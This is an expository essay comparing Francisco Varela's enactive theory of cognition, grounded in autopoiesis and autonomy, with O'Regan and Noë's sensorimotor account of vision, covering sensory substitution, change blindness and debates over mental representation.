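# Francisco Varela's enaction and O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception

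## What did Varela mean by enaction?

Enaction is the theory that perceiving and thinking are things a living body does, and that a creature's meaningful surroundings take shape through what it does. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela (1946–2001), the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch brought the idea into cognitive science with their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Ten years later, the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published a theory of vision in which seeing is a skilled way of exploring the world. Philosophers call both theories "enactive", but Varela started from the biology of the cell, while O'Regan and Noë started from how stimulation of the eye changes when the eye moves. The two groups reject much the same picture of perception but disagree about whether a perceiver must keep itself going, as a living thing does.

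### The view Varela opposed

From the 1950s to the 1970s, most cognitive scientists modeled the mind on the digital computer. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) describes a typical explanation of this kind, in which the senses turn stimulation into symbols and the brain manipulates the symbols by formal rules to solve a problem. The body matters no more to this explanation than the make of a computer matters to the program running on it. In the 1980s, connectionists replaced the symbols with patterns of activity in artificial neural networks, such as NETtalk, which learned to turn written text into speech sounds. Thompson objects that this left the overall approach unchanged. A designer still chose the inputs and decided what counted as a good output, and the states in between still stood for items in an outside domain specified beforehand.

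Varela and his co-authors were attacking this "standing for". In the blog post *The Enactive Approach*, Thompson explains that by a representation they meant a structure inside a cognitive system that has meaning because it corresponds to things in a world independent of the system. Many neuroscientists use the word more loosely. Thompson accepts that cells in the retina fire in step with the light that falls on them, but he objects when people go from this covariation to meaning without a theory of how the firing comes to mean anything. So when Varela and his co-authors write in the book that autonomous systems "do not operate by representation", they are denying that such systems rely on an inner copy of a ready-made world. They can still accept that brain activity varies with what goes on outside.

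### From the cell to autonomy

Varela's alternative grew out of his work with the biologist Humberto Maturana. In a 1970 paper, Maturana had written that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and he applied this to every organism, with or without a nervous system. Cognition here means acting effectively within the range of interactions open to a living thing. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, traces the later slogan "living is cognition" to Maturana's paper.

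Maturana and Varela argued that living things are distinguished by how they are organised, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A single cell shows how it works. The cell's membrane keeps the catalysts inside close enough together to sustain its chemical reactions. Without the membrane, the catalysts would drift away and the reactions would slow down or stop. The membrane needs constant repair, and the cell's metabolism in turn supplies the parts. Thompson lists three criteria for autopoiesis: a boundary, a network of molecular reactions inside it, and the network's continual regeneration of itself and the boundary. If something interrupts this cycle for long, the cell's contents diffuse into the surrounding chemicals and the cell no longer exists.

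In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela extended the idea of circular organisation beyond chemical systems. He called the more general kind of system autonomous and set two conditions for it, which Thompson (2005) restates in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*. The processes that make up the system must depend recursively on one another for their generation and their realisation as a network, and they must constitute the system as a unity "in whatever domain they exist". A cell is a unity in the chemical domain, but the members of an insect colony can also form an autonomous network, with a social and territorial boundary. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson adds a third condition, citing the same page of Varela: the processes must determine a domain of possible interactions with the environment. This condition provides a basis for cognition, because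 it makes what a system can encounter depend on how the system is put together.

The designers of a bank's cash machine control it from outside, its users give it inputs, and any output other than the desired one is an error. Varela thought dealing with an autonomous system was more like having a conversation, where an unsatisfactory outcome is a breach of understanding.

Varela called this circular organisation closure, now usually "operational closure". Ezequiel Di Paolo, the cognitive scientist who has done most to revise Varela's framework, and Thompson give a procedure for identifying it in *The Enactive Approach* (2012). A scientist watches several processes and interferes with them one at a time. Sometimes the interference only alters another process, as when she turns a thermostat and the room settles at a new temperature. Sometimes it stops the other process, as when she unplugs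 the air conditioner and nothing regulates the temperature any longer. In the second case the first process enables the other, and she draws an arrow from the first to the second. A set of processes is operationally closed when every member has at least one arrow arriving from another member and at least one leading to another member. In the cell, one arrow runs from membrane to metabolism and another runs back.

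Two separate loops with no arrow between them would also count as a single closed network if this test were read literally. Varela's second condition, that the processes form a unity, is still needed to exclude such cases.

A closed system still depends on its surroundings, and every organism must take in matter and energy to stay alive. A plant needs sunlight, so an arrow runs from the sun to the plant's photosynthesis. No arrow runs from the plant back to the sun, so the sun is outside the network.

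Varela applied the same idea to the nervous system. Nerves connect an animal's sensory surfaces to its muscles and glands, so what the animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Considered as a network of neurons, the system is closed: a change in one neuron always leads to changes in others, either across a synapse or indirectly through muscle, world and sense organ. Outside events can disturb and shape this activity, but they do not act as instructions. Thompson illustrates the difference with the cortical neurons that physiologists call feature detectors. An experimenter with a microelectrode finds a cell that fires for edges and concludes that it represents edges. The experimenter can observe both the edge and the cell, but the animal's brain cannot. Thompson infers that the "feature" belongs to the experimenter's description, and that what matters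 to the animal is the meaning its own neural activity makes of the stimulation. This argument counts against the idea that the brain consults a table of correspondences, but it is less clear that it counts against the view that the correspondence can guide behaviour without being consulted.

An obvious objection to calling the nervous system closed is that its loops run through the body and out into the world. Thompson replies in *Mind in Life* that one can always treat the nervous system as a component with functions inside the organism, but one is then talking about a different and larger system. He even grants that whether a system counts as autonomous is "context-dependent and interest-relative". In the later chapter, he and Di Paolo shift the emphasis, saying that the observer chooses which processes to watch, but whether those processes form a closed loop is a matter of fact. The two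 statements are just about compatible, but the enactive approach needs the second more than the first, because if cognition depends on autonomy, autonomy should not depend on the observer's interests.

### Precariousness, adaptivity and sense-making

Varela proposed that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, which he called the Closure Thesis. He compared it to Church's thesis in mathematics, which ties the informal notion of a calculation to the technical notion of a recursive function. A thesis of this kind can't be proved, though a counterexample could refute it. Di Paolo and Thompson found a problem with the converse, because some closed systems hardly count as autonomous. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a computer updates by fixed rules, each cell may hold its equilibrium state only because its neighbours hold theirs. These dependencies form a closed network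 that doesn't resemble a living thing in any way.

So they also require the processes to be precarious, a notion that Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, credit to Di Paolo. A process is precarious if it cannot continue without the network that enables it. This adds to closure because a process can have more than one support. If both the network and something outside it sustain a process, the outside support may be enough when the network is gone. Such a process belongs to a closed loop without being precarious. The wording became stronger over time. In the 2007 formulation that Thompson and Stapleton quote, isolated processes "would tend to run down or extinguish", whereas by 2012 a precarious process "necessarily stops".

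Every part of a precarious organism is on the way to stopping, and only the other parts prevent this, so the whole has to keep working to "buy time". Di Paolo and Thompson also conclude that a computer model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river is not wet. A programmer can write a rate of decay into the model, but that rate is one more rule for the program to follow, while in a real organism whatever plays the part of the rule can itself fail.

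Autopoiesis alone cannot explain how things can go better or worse for an organism. It supplies only one norm, to continue, and a system either meets it or falls apart. A flourishing cell and a cell one minute from collapse meet it equally well. Yet organisms get tired, fall ill and recover, and they act to improve their situation long before they are in danger of dying, as a bacterium does when it swims towards more sugar. To account for this, Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself in response to tendencies that bring it nearer to breakdown or take it further away.

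A system that registers some changes as improvements and others as threats has, in a modest sense, a point of view from which its surroundings are good, bad or indifferent for its own continuation. Relating to its surroundings in this way is called sense-making. Thompson and Stapleton hold that autopoiesis and adaptivity together are sufficient for sense-making, but that autopoiesis alone is not. They require adaptive autonomy for cognition in general, and an adaptive cell is the simplest case of such autonomy.

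This was a change of mind for Thompson. In the 2004 paper he had argued directly from autopoiesis to a self, from a self to a world, and from there to sense-making and cognition, expanding on Varela's own later slogan that living is sense-making. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had already objected that this kind of view confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson answered that adaptation is only the background condition of not having disintegrated, whereas cognition is the sense-making that underlies adaptation. His answer requires sense-making to involve more than not disintegrating. It is hard to see what else it could involve on the 2004 account, whereas Di Paolo's account identifies the addition as regulation.

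Critics often call the line of work from Varela, Thompson and Rosch to Di Paolo "autopoietic enactivism". Its proponents mostly dislike the label because of these additions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* lists "autonomist enactivism" as one suggested replacement. Thompson and Di Paolo say "the enactive approach".

### The name and the five ideas

The name "enaction" came later than the biology. Varela thought of it in Paris in the summer of 1986, when he and Thompson, then a first-year doctoral student, were beginning *The Embodied Mind*. He had previously called it "the hermeneutic approach", after the philosophical study of interpretation. To enact means to pass a law or, more generally, to carry out an action. Varela liked to explain the word with a line from the poet Antonio Machado about a path that exists only because somebody walks it. Rosch, an old friend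 of Varela's, joined them in 1989, according to Thompson's *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction*, and the three finished the book over the following year.

In his 2005 article, Thompson says that they introduced the term to unite five ideas. The first is that living beings are autonomous agents that generate and maintain themselves, and in doing so enact their own cognitive domains. The second is that the nervous system is also autonomous, and creates meaning rather than processing information as a computer does. Varela had developed these two ideas with Maturana and put them forward in 1979. The other three date from the 1991 book. The third is that cognition is embodied action. An animal's interactions with its environment influence but do not determine the patterns that form in its brain, and those patterns shape its further interactions. The fourth is that a cognitive being's world is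 a domain that its own activity brings forth. The book's main example of this is colour. The fifth is that experience is central to any understanding of the mind, so researchers have to investigate it carefully in its own right.

That last idea explains why a book about cognitive science spends so long on phenomenology and Buddhism. Phenomenology, founded by Edmund Husserl, is the philosophical tradition of describing experience as one lives through it. Varela and his coauthors took the notion of the lived body, the body as one perceives and acts with it, from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a later phenomenologist. But they thought that phenomenologists had retreated into commentary on their predecessors, and they looked to Buddhist meditation for a practical way to resume describing experience. They also took from the Madhyamaka school of Buddhist philosophy the idea that cognition and its objects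 depend on each other. Thompson regards this exchange between science and experience as the book's lasting contribution.

*The Embodied Mind* formally defines enaction in two parts: perception consists in perceptually guided action, and cognitive structures emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns that allow perception to guide action. The first part is deliberately circular. It describes a loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes its next movement, and it does not single out any part of that loop as perception.

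An experiment that Thompson describes in *Mind in Life* gives some idea of what "emerge" means in the second part. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and a colleague had people wag their two index fingers from side to side in time. At low speeds there are two comfortable ways of coordinating the fingers. As the speed rises, one of them becomes unstable, and at a critical frequency the fingers spontaneously switch to the other. The researchers' equations predict the switch without assuming an inner program that triggers it. The experiment shows only that an orderly pattern can arise without a plan, in a task far simpler than thinking.

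Neither half of the definition includes anything about cells, closure or staying alive, so someone could accept both halves without any interest in autopoiesis. Yet Thompson treats autonomy as the foundation of the enactive approach and as what separates it from other theories called "enactive". Varela died on 28 May 2001, before O'Regan and Noë's paper came out that October, so he could not say whether he agreed with Thompson in their case. Others, chiefly Thompson, made the comparison.

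## How do O'Regan and Noë explain seeing?

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, ask why activity in one part of the cortex should feel like seeing and activity in another part like hearing, when both consist of neurons firing. The standard answer goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller, who held in 1838 that the nerve pathway determines the kind of sensation. O'Regan and Noë object that naming a pathway does not explain why activity in it produces that sensation. If someone adds that the neurons there use a different chemical or perform a different calculation, one can still ask why that chemical or calculation should feel like seeing.

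O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an unmanned submarine around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the connections in the control cable. The dials and screens no longer make sense, but the engineers can press a lever, watch what changes, and gradually work out which lever turns the vessel and which screen shows the view from a camera. Similarly, according to O'Regan and Noë, an incoming nerve signal is visual because of how it changes when the body moves, not because anything in the signal itself marks it as visual. They call the laws governing these changes sensorimotor contingencies.

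### Laws of the eye and laws of the object

Some contingencies come from the sense organ. When the eye turns, the image slides across the retina and its lines change curvature, by an amount that depends on the size of the movement, the shape of the eyeball and the optics of the eye. Walking forwards makes the image expand, walking backwards makes it contract, and blinking removes it. Hearing follows different laws. Blinking or moving the eyes doesn't change a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at one ear and the other, and walking towards the source makes it louder while hardly affecting its pitch. For O'Regan and Noë, these differences make seeing unlike hearing. They point out that riding a horse also feels different from riding a motorcycle, and that nobody explains this by a special essence of horse-riding.

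Other contingencies come from the object. A viewer sees only the front of a thing, and as she walks around it, some parts come into view while others disappear. Its image shrinks with distance, and the light it reflects varies with the lighting. A hand exploring the object can close around it, and it feels no different in the dark. People who gain their sight late notice laws that everyone else takes for granted. One patient, blind from birth, was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned. A boy whom the surgeon William Cheselden treated in the 1720s could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it.

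Their clearest example is a straight line. When you look at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image falls on a great arc of the retina, like the equator on a globe. If you then look at a point above the line, the image moves to a part of the retina that has fewer colour receptors, and where the image would be curved if you flattened the retina out. The active region of the cortex changes from a thick band with tapering ends to a thin banana shape. On the traditional view, the brain needs a mechanism to undo this distortion, or the line would stop looking straight.

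If the eye instead moves along the line, the line's image stays on the same receptors, because a line shifted along its own length coincides with itself. (The argument assumes an infinitely long line.) If *R* is this set of receptors and *C* is the code that turns activity in the retina into activity in the cortex, then the cortical activity is *C*(*R*) both before and after the movement, whatever *C* may be. Even if someone scrambled the optic nerve or corrugated the retina, the cortical activity would still be the same before and after. The invariance is a property of straight lines and not of the code, so the brain can detect straightness without a straight picture inside it.

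Unchanging stimulation is not enough to identify a line, because a blank wall also produces no change whichever way the eye moves. For a line, stimulation must stay constant when the eye moves in one direction and change when it moves in others. Even a hoop around the viewer's head at eye level fits this pattern, because its image also lies on a great arc. She would have to raise or lower her head to find out that it is curved. The brain must also keep track of which way the eye has moved, although it no longer has to straighten the image.

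### Mastery and awareness

The input to a camera on a motor also changes in lawful ways as the camera moves, so O'Regan and Noë add that a perceiver must have mastered these laws, which means being attuned to them. A working missile guidance system is attuned in this sense to how its target shifts in view when the missile turns. A person's mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface deforms as the eye moves over it, but people notice at once when the laws change. For example, when someone gets new glasses, the world seems to distort for a while whenever she moves her head.

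The perceiver must also be exercising this mastery now. Someone who is familiar with bottles and faces has both kinds of mastery all day, but she sees a bottle only while she is using the kind that applies to bottles. The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay had already suggested that seeing a bottle is like holding one with your eyes shut. Your fingers touch only a few patches of glass, and after a while your skin hardly responds even to those. Yet you feel a whole bottle, because you are ready for what would happen if you moved your hand. Higher up, the bottle would get narrower, and lower down, you would reach the rough edge of the label.

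In their reply to the commentaries published with the paper, O'Regan and Noë accept that perception can occur without action, and describe the perceiver as poised and ready. "Exercising" mastery therefore cannot simply mean moving. This lets them avoid the objection that people can see while keeping still, but leaves it rather unclear how exercising mastery differs from having it without using it.

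On O'Regan and Noë's theory, to be visually aware of something is to exercise mastery of the relevant sensorimotor contingencies and also to use this in thought and planning. A driver talking to a friend may steer and adjust her speed to the traffic, and so be attuned to what is in front of her, without noticing that the car ahead is red. She becomes aware of the colour when she thinks about it, mentions it or takes it into account in a decision. Awareness comes in degrees. For example, a driver waiting at a red light may not notice its colour, but still realise because of it that she is going to be late.

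### Seeing through the skin

If the laws matter and the nerve pathway does not, something like vision should be possible through the skin. Paul Bach-y-Rita began developing a device for this with Carter Collins and others in 1964. It used a 20 by 20 grid of vibrators to reproduce a camera's picture on the user's skin. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* reports that blind and blindfolded people could use it to judge the position, relative size, shape and movement of objects, but were easily overwhelmed by the amount of detail outdoors.

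In the earliest trials the camera stood still while the experimenters placed objects in front of it, and blind participants mostly failed to identify them. They succeeded only after they could move the camera themselves, and they began to perceive the objects as out in front of them. Trained users could easily switch the vibrators from the back to the forehead. One of them was wearing the vibrators on his back when somebody zoomed the camera in. He threw his head backwards and raised his arms in front of him, as if something were approaching.

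O'Regan and Noë call the camera result an "empirical verification" of their theory's central claim. They take it from a 1970 report and don't say how many people took part. A moving camera provides more views of an object than a fixed one, so the comparison doesn't show whether users needed to control the movement or just needed the extra views. Having somebody else move the camera would show which they needed. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a similar experiment with kittens in 1963. They harnessed two kittens to a carousel so that one walked while the other hung in the air and was carried round with it. Both received the same visual stimulation, but only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, uses the experiment as evidence, but adds that the passive kitten was not blind and could still learn from moving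 its eyes and head. The experiment supports the claim that animals learn to see by moving more strongly than it supports the claim that seeing consists in what they learn.

Charles Lenay built a much simpler device, with a single light sensor on the user's finger and a beep or vibration whenever it points at a lamp. Users soon stop noticing the signal and report an object in front of them, even at moments when the device is silent. The geometry gives an exact example of a contingency. Suppose that the sensor is on the forearm and the lamp is straight ahead of the shoulder at a distance *L*, measured in lengths of the upper arm. If the upper arm makes an angle α with the torso and the forearm makes an angle β with the upper arm, the sensor stays on the lamp as long as

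*L* = sin α − cos α · tan(α + β).

The curve relating α to β is different for each distance. If you raise your upper arm from your side to 45 degrees, you have to open your elbow by 22.5 degrees to keep the sensor on a lamp one arm-length away, but by about 47 degrees if the lamp is five arm-lengths away. The movement that keeps the beep going therefore carries information about distance that no single beep carries.

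O'Regan and Noë say that the experience becomes partly visual. The vibrations change with position and size much as an image does, but they provide no colour or stereoscopic depth. Later evidence conflicts on whether the experience becomes visual. According to *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, some long-term users of the vOICe, which turns images into sound, may see colours or textures. But Kupers and colleagues trained blind people to use a display on the tongue and then stimulated their visual cortex magnetically. Three of eight people who had gone blind early, and one of five who had gone blind late, felt something on the tongue, which none had felt before training. Müller's followers would not expect stimulation of the visual cortex to produce touch, but the result gives no sign that touch had become sight.

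Researchers in Osnabrück have tried to add a contingency that humans don't normally have. Their feelSpace belt vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues had nine people wear it during all their waking hours for seven weeks, while five others did similar outdoor training without a belt. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. One wearer wrote that space was "getting wider and deeper". The controls had no dummy belt, so expectation may account for some of the difference. The belt also made no significant difference when participants had to find their way back to the start of a winding route.

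The physiological results are harder to interpret. Wearers had more REM sleep on the first night of training, as one would expect if they were learning a skill, but a second sleep measure fell when the researchers had expected it to rise. Brain scans showed a change in motor areas over the seven weeks, but it did not differ significantly between wearers and controls, so it may have been unrelated to the belt.

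A larger experiment found clearer effects on behaviour. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 people who had trained with the belt for six weeks with 26 controls who had neither belt nor training. After exploring a virtual city for two and a half hours, the wearers pointed to its buildings about 10 degrees more accurately and found their way about 44 seconds faster, judging by the medians. These effects were small, and the wearers had the belt on during both tests, so they may only have been using it as a compass. With the belt off, they were far better than the controls at pointing north, but nobody had told the controls where north was.

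In *Sensory augmentation*, Schumann and O'Regan (2017) come closer to showing a change in perception. They converted the listener's head direction relative to north into a sound that behaved like a distant source. After brief training with a signal that exaggerated or understated how far the head had turned, people felt their own rotation as larger or smaller, even without the signal. The new contingency had altered an existing sense, although a theorist who explains perception by internal models could call this recalibration. Schumann and O'Regan also concede that sensory substitution devices may produce cognitive rather than perceptual experience, a more cautious position than O'Regan took in 2001.

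### What *Action in Perception* added

Noë's book *Action in Perception* (2004) extends the theory from vision to perception in general. His model of perceiving is a blind person tapping her way around a cluttered room. He claims that the ability to perceive consists partly in an implicit understanding of how stimulation varies with movement, which he calls sensorimotor knowledge. This goes further than the view, which most people would accept, that movement helps us to perceive as carrying a camera to the right spot helps us to take a picture. Paralysed people still have sensorimotor knowledge, so his theory does not imply that they are blind. But anyone who had visual sensations without this knowledge would have what he calls experiential blindness.

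Noë finds an example of what he calls "experiential blindness" in people who have had cataracts removed after a lifetime of blindness. They receive light and colour but at first cannot make out a face. Noë admits that their visual systems may not have developed normally, which would make the sensations themselves abnormal, so he puts more weight on experiments in which people with normal sight wore distorting lenses. One of Ivo Kohler's participants saw walls slant and trucks bend whenever he moved his head. People eventually adapt to such lenses, but when this man took his off, the distortions returned, even though his eyes were receiving the same kind of stimulation as before the experiment. Noë argues that the man's knowledge of how stimulation depends on movement had changed. This is good evidence that experience depends on more than stimulation. The word "blindness" is less convincing,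 because the man could tell that the bending thing was a truck, and one could just as well say that he saw a distorted world.

The book also tries to explain how we can perceive what is out of sight. In a second *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë gives the example of a tomato on a table. Its back is hidden, yet it is somehow present to the viewer, who doesn't feel that she is guessing at it. Noë answers that she knows how to bring it into view. He treats constant properties in a similar way. A plate looks elliptical from an angle, and for him, seeing that it is round means understanding how this appearance would change as one moved.

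Noë claims that even the front of the tomato is present only as something the viewer can explore, so that experience is "virtual all the way in". A reviewer of *Action in Perception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews looks at a cherry tomato held some way off and finds that its surface seems fully present at a glance. He suggests that vision presents some things in fine detail and others coarsely, and that not everything is merely potential. Noë's account works better for the back of the tomato than for the front, because only the back is plainly both hidden and present.

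### Bodiliness, grabbiness and two gaps

In their reply to commentators, O'Regan and Noë explain how seeing something differs from just knowing that it is there. They compare a book on the table in front of you with a book in the next room. If you blink, lean over or turn your head, the stimulation you receive from the book on the table changes, but your awareness of the book next door does not. They call this dependence of stimulation on bodily movement "bodiliness". If a mouse suddenly shifts the book on the table, your eyes flick towards it before you have decided to look, but they don't react to a mouse in the next room. They call this power of a sudden change to capture attention "grabbiness".

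O'Regan and Noë use these two features to explain why a sight seems to force itself on us and seems continuous. The book seems present because the slightest movement, by you or by it, affects your senses or draws your attention. It seems continuously present because you find it whenever you look, and this feeling doesn't require a corresponding continuous process in the brain.

Philosophers speak of an "explanatory gap" between physical processes and experience. The comparative gap concerns why an experience has one character rather than another, for example visual rather than auditory, while the absolute gap concerns why there is any experience at all. As Thompson points out, the philosopher Susan Hurley and Noë claimed in 2003 to bridge only the comparative gap, and took it for granted that there is a subject who has experiences. With O'Regan and the philosopher Erik Myin, however, Noë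 claims to bridge the absolute gap as well.

The comparative claim is stronger, because the laws of seeing and hearing differ in ways that match differences in experience. In the main part of the 2001 paper, O'Regan and Noë argue that the problem of the absolute gap rests on a mistake. They say there is no single sensation of driving a Porsche, only the way the car accelerates and corners and the driver's confident grasp of this. Seeing red, they argue, is also something we do, with no inner quality left over to explain. In their reply, they take a more positive approach and explain each feature they find in an experience of seeing: it is visual, forcibly present, ongoing and hard to put into words. If the experience consists only of these features, they have explained why it occurs, but their critics dispute that it consists only of these. Stevan Harnad, the journal's editor, objected that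 "what is seen is felt, not merely registered". Someone who believes that a system could have bodiliness and grabbiness without feeling anything can accept the whole explanation and still ask why we feel something.

### The links to Varela

Varela's work plays a small part in the 2001 paper. In a historical section, O'Regan and Noë name MacKay as their main inspiration and describe Maturana and Varela's work as a related viewpoint, because it also emphasises the coupling of sensing and movement. They cite *The Embodied Mind* for the idea that an animal enacts its experience as it explores its environment. They do not mention autopoiesis in that section.

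O'Regan and Noë had personal connections to Varela's circle. In 1998, Luiz Pessoa, Thompson and Noë published an article on how the visual system deals with missing information, and O'Regan wrote a commentary on it whose title ended with "Pinning Down 'Enaction'". Noë and Thompson later edited an anthology on perception and wrote about the neural basis of consciousness. In a note to his book, Noë says that he borrowed the word "enactive" from Varela and Thompson but does not use it in "exactly their sense". He describes their sense as including the idea that animal and environment determine each other, whereas his own requires only that perceiving depend on, and partly consist in, sensorimotor knowledge.

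## Do the two theories agree about representation and the perceived world?

Both theories deny that seeing depends on an inner copy of the world. O'Regan and Noë argue that a perceiver who can look again at any moment has little need for one. Varela, Thompson and Rosch also deny that the world's features are all settled before any animal deals with it. Someone could reject the inner copy and still believe that those features are settled in advance, and for years this was roughly Noë's position.

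### The world as an outside memory

People feel that they see a whole scene in detail, but the eye picks up fine detail only near the point it is looking at, and that point keeps jumping. The traditional explanation is that the brain combines successive glimpses into a panorama, using a signal about the eye's direction to put each one in the right place. O'Regan and Noë reply that measurements show this signal is far too inaccurate for that. It indicates a movement up to 200 milliseconds before the eye moves, and becomes accurate only about a second after the eye stops.

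O'Regan and Noë propose that the brain needs no internal panorama because the perceiver can always consult the scene itself. O'Regan had already called the world an "outside memory" in 1992. You can call your kitchen to mind while sitting in your office, but you aren't thinking about it until you do. Similarly, you can find out about any part of a scene by shifting your eyes or attention. You seem to see everything because you see whatever you check, much as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever you open the door. This outside memory is more vivid than ordinary memory because of "grabbiness", the tendency of sudden changes in a scene to draw your attention. By contrast, nothing alerts you if you forget a Latin noun overnight.

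If this is right, people should miss even large changes when something stops the change from attracting attention. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested this with 48 colour pictures of real scenes, in each of which one thing vanished, moved or changed colour. The original appeared twice for 240 milliseconds, then the altered version twice, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds after each showing. The cycle ran for up to a minute, and ten observers pressed a key when they saw the change. Five other people had described the scenes beforehand. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to things at least three of the five had mentioned, and 10.9 seconds for things none had, although those changes covered a slightly larger area. Without the blanks, they needed only 0.9 seconds.

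Observers found a change much faster when a word on the screen told them where to look, so the flicker had not made the pictures hard to see. Showing each picture for longer hardly helped. The researchers took the results to support the idea that people never form a complete, detailed representation of their surroundings.

Missing a change does not prove that nothing was stored, because noticing one requires both keeping a record of the old scene and comparing it with the new one. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) lists four ways in which a detailed record could exist and the change still go unnoticed. The record may fade or be replaced by the next picture before the two are compared. It may lie in a pathway that the comparison process cannot reach, or be in a format that the process cannot use. Or the person may not make the comparison. At that time, no study had ruled out all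 four. In one experiment, a building disappeared from a photograph over 12 seconds, and many observers noticed nothing. When they saw the original picture again, they realised that the building had gone, so they must have stored something about it.

Rensink, who had led the 1997 experiment, replied to Noë with Simons in *Change Blindness, Representations, and Consciousness* (2005). They called their own early inference from change blindness to sparse representations "overly strong", though they still found the idea of such representations appealing. Even the 1997 explanation had included a brief visual memory, which each new picture overwrites, and a more durable store for whatever the observer attends to.

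O'Regan and Noë also cite evidence that doesn't depend on noticing changes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search the same display for one target after another, in some experiments 350 times, and their searches got no faster. People who had memorised a display and searched it from memory were faster than people who could see it. So people could store the display, but still looked at it when it was available. This fits the idea of an outside memory, as evidence about what people use rather than what they have stored.

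After 18 days in spectacles that swapped left and right, Kohler's participant Grill saw cars driving on the correct side of the street, but their number plates still looked like mirror writing. If he had been consulting a single inner picture, the car and its plate should have turned round together. But several partial representations, each adapting at its own pace, could produce this result.

O'Regan and Noë allow for partial representations of some kind. They accept that the visual cortex contains maps of the visual field, and that something happens in the brain when people fail to notice the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they deny that these processes build a picture whose layout explains the layout of what we see. They compare this to a computer, which can put letters on a screen without having little letters in its electronics.

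### Varela's broader target

O'Regan and Noë treat the world as an outside memory that the perceiver consults instead of copying, and even write that it "serves as its own, external, representation". *The Embodied Mind*, however, describes cognition as "not the representation of a pregiven world by a pregiven mind". A world that the perceiver consults could be as pregiven as one that she copies, so for Varela, the outside memory would remove the copy but keep the deeper assumption that the world is pregiven.

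Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, makes the same complaint about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Some of its supporters conclude that we directly experience only the contents of the brain's model. Thompson answers that scientists know about brains through perception. If we perceive only the model's contents, then the brain that supposedly produces the model is itself part of those contents, and the theory has lost its physical basis. A defender could reply that knowing brains indirectly is still knowing them. The objection also doesn't apply to anyone who thinks that we perceive the world itself by means of an internal model. It does show that Varela's group wanted to avoid a picture in which a model stands between a perceiver and a finished world.

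### Does mastery bring representation back?

O'Regan and Noë's wording in 2001 makes it doubtful that they had got rid of representations. They write that the laws the brain extracts from a shape's distortions are what "codes" shape. They say that the contingencies of every object a person has come across are "recorded" and stay "latent" until she comes across that object again, as a missile might store programs for following different kinds of plane. They also suggest that a "distributed representation", which combines information about the eye's position with information from the retina, could supply the knowledge their theory requires.

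Netland (2022) reports in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* that Varela's successors Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran complained in 2017 of a "representational pull" in this way of talking. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their own position radical enactivism, had made a similar complaint in 2012. If mastery is knowledge that the perceiver stores and then applies to her stimulation, perceiving happens within her after all, and the world only provides the input. For Di Paolo and his colleagues, mastery belongs to the whole agent as it interacts with its surroundings, so one cannot find it in the agent alone.

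O'Regan had by then restated the theory with the philosopher Jan Degenaar. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, compare mastery to the ability to cycle. A cyclist can balance on a bumpy road, take a bend and steer round obstacles, all in continual contact with the road and the wind. They think it unhelpful to describe her as using an internal representation. Similarly, the missile guidance system shows its attunement in how it responds when the target moves, and nobody has to look inside it for a description of the target.

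Netland thinks that this version avoids the pressure to posit representations, and as an account of what mastery is, it does. But learning to ride changed something in the cyclist, and a neuroscientist may still ask what changed and whether it represents anything. Degenaar and O'Regan can say that her ability does not consist in that inner change, but that leaves open whether the change is a representation.

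Whether the two theories agree depends on the kind of representation. A stored law about how stimulation varies with movement is an awkward example of what Varela's group meant by the term, because it concerns the perceiver's body as much as anything in an independent world. Still, O'Regan and Noë hold that such laws let the brain detect real properties of objects, such as straightness. To call the stored law a representation of straightness, a philosopher would only need to add that it has the function of indicating straightness. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë had no argument against this more modest kind of representation as strong as their argument against inner pictures.

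Noë has kept the word "knowledge". In *The enactive approach: a briefer statement* (2021), he says that "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism" would be a better name for his view, because the contingencies are not enough for perception unless the animal knows them. This knowledge is know-how, which animals without language also have. Some philosophers hold that knowing how to do something is just knowing, in a practical way, that such-and-such is a way to do it. Noë replies that nobody can know that something is so without understanding it, and that understanding is itself partly a practical ability, so knowing that something is so depends on know-how.

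He also gives a more general argument against inner pictures and sentences. He thinks a theory of mind must explain presence, the fact that the world shows up for us at all. People make pictures to show something to somebody. A picture in the head would therefore need a viewer to whom things already show up, so it could not explain why they do. This argument works well against pictures, but the many scientists who use "representation" for states that nobody looks at would want a separate argument.

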